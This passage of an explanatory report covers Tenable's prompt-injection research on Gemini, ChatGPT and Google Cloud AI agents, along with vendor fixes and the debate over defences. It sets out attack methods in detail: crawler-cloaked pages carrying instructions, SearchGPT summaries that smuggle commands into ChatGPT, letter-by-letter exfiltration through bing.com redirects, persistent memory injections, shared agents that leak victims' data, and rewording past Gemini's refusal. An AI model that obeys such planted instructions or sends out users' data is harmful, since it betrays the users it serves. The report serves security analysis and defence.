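The browsing flaw was not a complete attack on its own, because an attacker still needed a way to get the prompt to Gemini. Tenable wrote that, combined with a successful prompt injection, the flaw gave the researchers "a reliable attack path from infiltration to exfiltration". That is plausible, and a planted search that made Gemini use the Browsing Tool would have removed the need for the victim to click a link. But Tenable's write-up doesn't show that combination step by step. It describes the search attack with a link and the browsing attack with a test prompt.

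Google fixed the browsing flaw in 63 days, and Tenable confirmed a day later that the attack no longer worked. Tenable describes the fix in one sentence, saying that Google now prevents indirect prompt injections from sending data out through browsing. It doesn't explain how, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a differently worded prompt would get through.

### Ratings, headlines and Google's response

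Tenable rated the one new way out as more severe than either of the new ways in.

| Flaw | Tenable's rating | Reported | Bounty | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist (logs) | Medium | 19 December 2024 | 6 February 2025 | 5 March 2025 |
| Search Personalization | Medium | 4 April 2025 | 10 April 2025 | No exact date; advisory published 25 July 2025 |
| Browsing Tool | High | 16 April 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 18 June 2025 |

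Much of this was public before the name "Gemini Trifecta" appeared on 30 September 2025. Tenable had published the log advisory on 19 March and the search advisory in July, and Matan had given his talk on the log flaw on 1 July. The September announcement presented the three flaws together as ways to get malicious instructions into Gemini and data out of it. It attracted far more attention, partly because the press release was more dramatic than the advisories.

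KBI.Media's *Tenable Exposes AI Flaws in Google Gemini* reprints the release, with its headline that the flaws "Could Have Let Hackers Steal Data From Millions". Tenable gave no count to support this. CIO World Asia's *Tenable Discloses AI Deficiencies in Google Gemini* (2025) reworded the headline as "millions of users". The figure makes sense only as a rough guess at how many people used the affected products, not how many could have had their data stolen, since each victim would have had to open a malicious page, ask about a poisoned log or receive a planted prompt in some other way.

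Tenable did not rate any of the three flaws "Critical", the rating it had given to CloudImposer and to the copied reports in Looker Studio. Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite* called all three "critical", but Tenable's own ratings are a better guide to severity.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on the flaws, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), classes them as an "AI incident" on the grounds that "the harm has occurred". That explanation, which an AI system wrote, appears to be wrong. According to the monitor's notes on two of the news reports, nobody had reported any actual theft or exploitation, and its note on another classes the case as a hazard, meaning harm that might happen. The entry also includes local newspaper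 stories about a password-stealing scam, which seems to be a separate matter.

Tenable ran its tests on mock victims and doesn't mention any real ones. It also doesn't say whether Google searched for past misuse, so the evidence that nobody exploited the flaws is weaker than for CloudImposer, where Google compared checksums.

Google seems to have said little in public about the Trifecta. SecurityWeek reported the fixes based on Tenable's account and quoted no comment from Google. The closest to a public statement is Google's June account of its defences, in which it thanks several outside researchers by name but not Matan. In private, Google classed the search and browsing flaws as an "Abuse Risk" and paid for all three reports, which is good evidence that it considered the flaws real problems. Tenable doesn't disclose the amounts. For scale, Google's AI-related bounties to all researchers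 totalled $890,000 in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026).

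## What else has Matan found in AI products, and what does he conclude?

While Google was working on the first Gemini report, Matan and two Tenable colleagues, Yarden Curiel and Moshe Bernstein, were trying to get OpenAI to act on a report about ChatGPT.

### The ChatGPT search flaw

ChatGPT answers questions about recent events by searching the web, partly through Microsoft's Bing, and reading a few of the results. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection*, which credits all three researchers, explains how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker writes a page on a subject that people are likely to ask about, raises its position in Bing's results and adds instructions for ChatGPT. If someone then asks which of two obscure vacuum cleaners to buy and ChatGPT reads that page, it may recommend the one the attacker sells, and the user can't easily tell why.

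Bing would be unlikely to list a page that contained only instructions to an AI, so the researchers built a site with two versions of the same page. The site could recognise OpenAI's crawler, the program that visits websites for ChatGPT, by technical details in its requests. It showed the instructions only to visitors that sent those details, and showed Bing and human readers a harmless page.

Tenable rated the flaw "Medium", presumably because it let an attacker change an answer but not steal anything. The general weakness was already public when Tenable sent OpenAI the full details. Six days earlier, on 24 December 2024, The Guardian had published its own tests of how web pages could manipulate ChatGPT's search.

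Tenable had trouble getting the report to the right people. An automatic reply directed it to Bugcrowd, the outside platform that handles OpenAI's bug bounties. Tenable was also reporting a flaw in ChatGPT's memory at the time, and it had similar trouble there, according to the timeline in its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025). When Tenable explained that it couldn't use Bugcrowd, OpenAI answered that the bounty program was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day, an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable had been using the correct email address.

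OpenAI acknowledged the search report in January and twice said it would check with the relevant teams. Tenable published the flaw on 24 March 2025, 91 days after its first message, before OpenAI had released a fix.

### HackedGPT

On 5 November 2025, Tenable published the search attack again as one of seven ChatGPT weaknesses that it collectively called HackedGPT. Bernstein and Matan did most of the research, with contributions from Curiel, according to Hackread's *New ChatGPT Vulnerabilities Let Hackers Steal Data, Hijack Memory*.

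Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes two more ways to get instructions into ChatGPT. An attacker could leave them in a comment under a blog post and wait for someone to ask ChatGPT to summarize the post. Or the attacker could send a link that opened ChatGPT with a message already typed in, which ChatGPT submitted without asking the user.

To protect users' data from malicious web pages, OpenAI has ChatGPT pass the job of reading a page to a separate model, SearchGPT, which can't see the user's conversation or "memories" (ChatGPT's equivalent of Gemini's saved information). Tenable got around this by making SearchGPT end its summary of a page with new instructions. The summary became part of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed the instructions when the user next wrote something. A display bug let the researchers hide the instructions from the user in a block of computer code.

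The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. OpenAI checks links and images before ChatGPT displays them, but the check always approved addresses at bing.com. Bing gives every site in its search results a bing.com address that forwards visitors to the site, so an attacker whose site was in Bing had an approved address. Adding data to one of these addresses breaks it, so the researchers listed a separate page in Bing for each letter of the alphabet. To steal the word "Leeds", an attacker would make ChatGPT load the pages for L, E, E, D and S in turn, and the attacker's server would record the order.

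The remaining weakness let the planted instructions make ChatGPT save a memory that would cause it to leak data in every later conversation until the user deleted that memory.

Tenable built four complete attacks from these parts and showed three of them working on ChatGPT 5, then the latest version. It showed the memory attack only on the older ChatGPT 4o. Its claims about reach are weaker. Tenable called the search attack "unprecedented", although it had published much the same attack in March. The test question was about "LLM Ninjas", a joke name for Tenable's own team, so the malicious site had almost no competition in the search results. An attacker targeting people who ask about mortgages would have to outrank the banks. The researchers also tested the comment attack on their own blogs, where no moderator would delete the comment.

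Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) acknowledges that someone else had presented similar research on the link check at Black Hat Europe in 2024. Tenable learned of that research after reporting its own findings to OpenAI.

OpenAI fixed some of the seven weaknesses, but slowly. The best documented is the flaw in links that submit a message, which Tenable reported on 15 April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to everyone on 30 April. Six days later Tenable found that the attack still worked, and OpenAI asked Tenable for suggestions. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that on 11 July, three days before the planned publication, OpenAI said it had restricted automatic submission and improved its link check. The improved check evidently still approved Bing's addresses, because Tenable later used them in its attacks on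 ChatGPT 5. Tenable didn't list which weaknesses remained open in November.

### Google's AI agents

Matan's next credited finding in an AI product was another confused deputy problem, and exploiting it needed no prompt injection. Dialogflow is a Google service for building chatbots, which can use tools such as a database search. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025), which credits Matan alone, explains that some of these tools ran with the permissions of Dialogflow's own service account. Someone who was allowed to edit a chatbot's tools could point one at another Google service and start programs without authorization.

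The advisory calls the flaw "critical" in its text but rates it "Low". In September 2025, Google had told Tenable what impact Google's own tests showed, which may explain the difference. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 11 October.

Two more serious flaws involved AI agents that an attacker could share with a victim. Tenable Research found both, but it isn't confirmed that Matan worked on either.

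Conversational Analytics, a feature of Looker Studio, lets people build an agent that answers questions about a set of data. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration through Conversational Analytics* describes how an attacker could build an agent with hidden instructions, then alter the request that saved it to connect the agent to the victim's data. The attacker couldn't read that data. But when the victim sent the agent any message, even "hello", the agent fetched the data using the victim's access and put it into the address of an image on the attacker's server. Google had already blocked this use of images in the Gemini assistant, but the block evidently didn't extend to Looker Studio.

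The attacker had to know where the victim's data was stored, including the table's name, and had to persuade the victim to use the agent. Tenable rated the flaw "High" and reported it on 3 June 2025. In late July, Google said it had fixed the bug but was still working to close a possible way around the fix. It finished before the agreed publication date of 1 October.

Six months after the Looker Studio report, Tenable reported a similar attack in BigQuery Canvas, a workspace where colleagues can analyse data together with help from Gemini. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* explains that the attacker attached harmless data to the assistant, wrote hidden instructions that named the victim's table and shared the canvas. When the victim greeted the assistant, it copied the victim's private data into the canvas. Unlike the Looker Studio attack,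 this one didn't require the attacker to alter a request.

A victim who noticed couldn't protect their data by leaving without saving. If the attacker tried to save the canvas from their own computer, they saw an error message, but Google's server still kept the victim's data. The attacker could then read it by refreshing the page.

Google paid a bounty in January 2026 and told Tenable to expect a fix by 6 March. On 18 March it said it had added a warning for users, which the advisory lists as the only solution. This is a weak remedy, because the victim in Tenable's attack only said hello to an assistant in a shared document, and people tend to click through warnings in tools they use every day. Google could instead have limited a shared assistant to the data visibly attached to it, which would protect people who ignore warnings.

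Google also shows a security message when Gemini summarises a file and a defence stops malicious instructions in it. The message tells the user what happened and links to a help page. The Canvas warning, by contrast, leaves users to protect themselves.

### What Matan says about AI security

Matan's public statements on AI security are few and short. Most come from Tenable's press release on the Gemini Trifecta, which CIO World Asia (2025) reprinted almost in full. He argues that Gemini is useful because it draws on logs, searches and web pages, and that this ability "can become a liability if attackers poison those inputs". His research supports this well, since in the Gemini and ChatGPT attacks the malicious text arrived through material the assistant was supposed to read.

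He also warns that "the platform itself can become the attack vehicle". An attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's computer if the victim's assistant will fetch the data and send it out. The agents in Looker Studio are an example, since the attacker had no access to the data and used the victim's access instead.

Matan recommends building AI systems that are "resilient by design, not by reaction". SecurityBrief UK's *Critical Gemini flaws exposed risks of AI-enabled data theft* (2025) also quotes him calling for "layered defenses that prevent small cracks from becoming systemic exposures". He doesn't say what such a design would contain, so the recommendation is hard to dispute or act on.

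In its press release, Tenable also gives more specific advice. It recommends that security teams treat AI features as ways in for attackers, check logs and search histories for planted text, watch for unusual requests to outside servers, and test their AI tools with prompt injections. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds cleaning the text that reaches the AI and checking its context. A company with a security team could follow this advice, but someone who uses Gemini at home couldn't follow most of it.

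The advice also suits Tenable's business. Tenable wrote in its Trifecta post that protecting AI tools requires "visibility into where they exist", which its products offer. It later cited the ChatGPT flaws in a post about managing AI exposure. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and Matan shares part of it. In the abstract of *Read Between The Logs*, he promised to teach defenders to monitor their logs for malicious prompts.

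Some widely quoted lines about HackedGPT are Bernstein's, not Matan's. *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that people should "assume that AI tools can be manipulated and design controls accordingly".

No public statement by Matan on wider AI risk, alignment or regulation has turned up.

### Can prompt injection be fixed?

Layered defences matter largely because nobody seems to have a complete fix for prompt injection. Tenable wrote in its HackedGPT post that prompt injection would "probably not be fixed systematically in the near future". Security specialists told IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) that it was an inherent weakness of generative AI and tough to defend against. James Wickett, who runs DryRun Security, told Hackread that "even OpenAI could not prevent these attacks completely". These sources all work in security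 and gain from concern about it, but the companies that make the assistants don't describe the problem as solved either.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a "defense-in-depth" strategy, which uses several defences because some are expected to fail. In 2026 Google Cloud still listed prompt injection among the new kinds of attack on AI systems. That June, the security company SafeBreach (2026) reported getting past Google's newer restrictions on Gemini with instructions hidden in messages to an Android phone.

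SQL injection, an older attack on databases, helps explain why prompt injection persists. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from other text this way. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has rejected the idea that prompt injection is the new SQL injection.

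Companies can block some data theft without a complete fix, as OpenAI has done with links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on an independent researcher's blog, explains that OpenAI now keeps a list of web addresses its crawler has found. ChatGPT can open those freely, but it treats an address it has put together itself as unsafe. This blocks the simplest kind of theft, because adding the user's data to an address creates a new one that isn't on the list.

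An attacker can still steal data one letter at a time if they get a page for each letter onto the list. The blog's author described that trick in 2023, two years before HackedGPT, and OpenAI discusses it in its own paper. The author concludes that leaking data through links is "not a solved problem", though the attacks have become more complex.

That added complexity is the best argument for Matan's layers. If ChatGPT had read web pages itself, a malicious comment could have been used to extract the user's memories directly. Because OpenAI had put a separate model and a link check in the way, Tenable had to find ways to pass instructions between the models and hide them, as well as a trusted address to send the data through. OpenAI could fix each of these weaknesses without solving prompt injection, and any one fix would make the attack harder to carry out or easier to spot.

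HackedGPT also shows how a layer can fail. OpenAI kept SearchGPT away from the user's data but let its replies into a conversation with a model that had access to that data. According to Mitchell, Tenable later recommended that companies isolate browsing, search and memory from one another. That will only work if companies also control the text that passes between these features.

Some layers of defence are more reliable than others. Tenable got past Gemini's refusal to send out saved information by rewording the request, so a defence that relies on the model's judgement may depend on the attacker's phrasing. Ordinary software can enforce a fixed rule whatever the wording, for example that an assistant may not open outside web pages while it is handling private data. That rule would make the assistant less useful, because it couldn't look up restaurants near the user's home, which is the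 kind of task people give it access to their data for.
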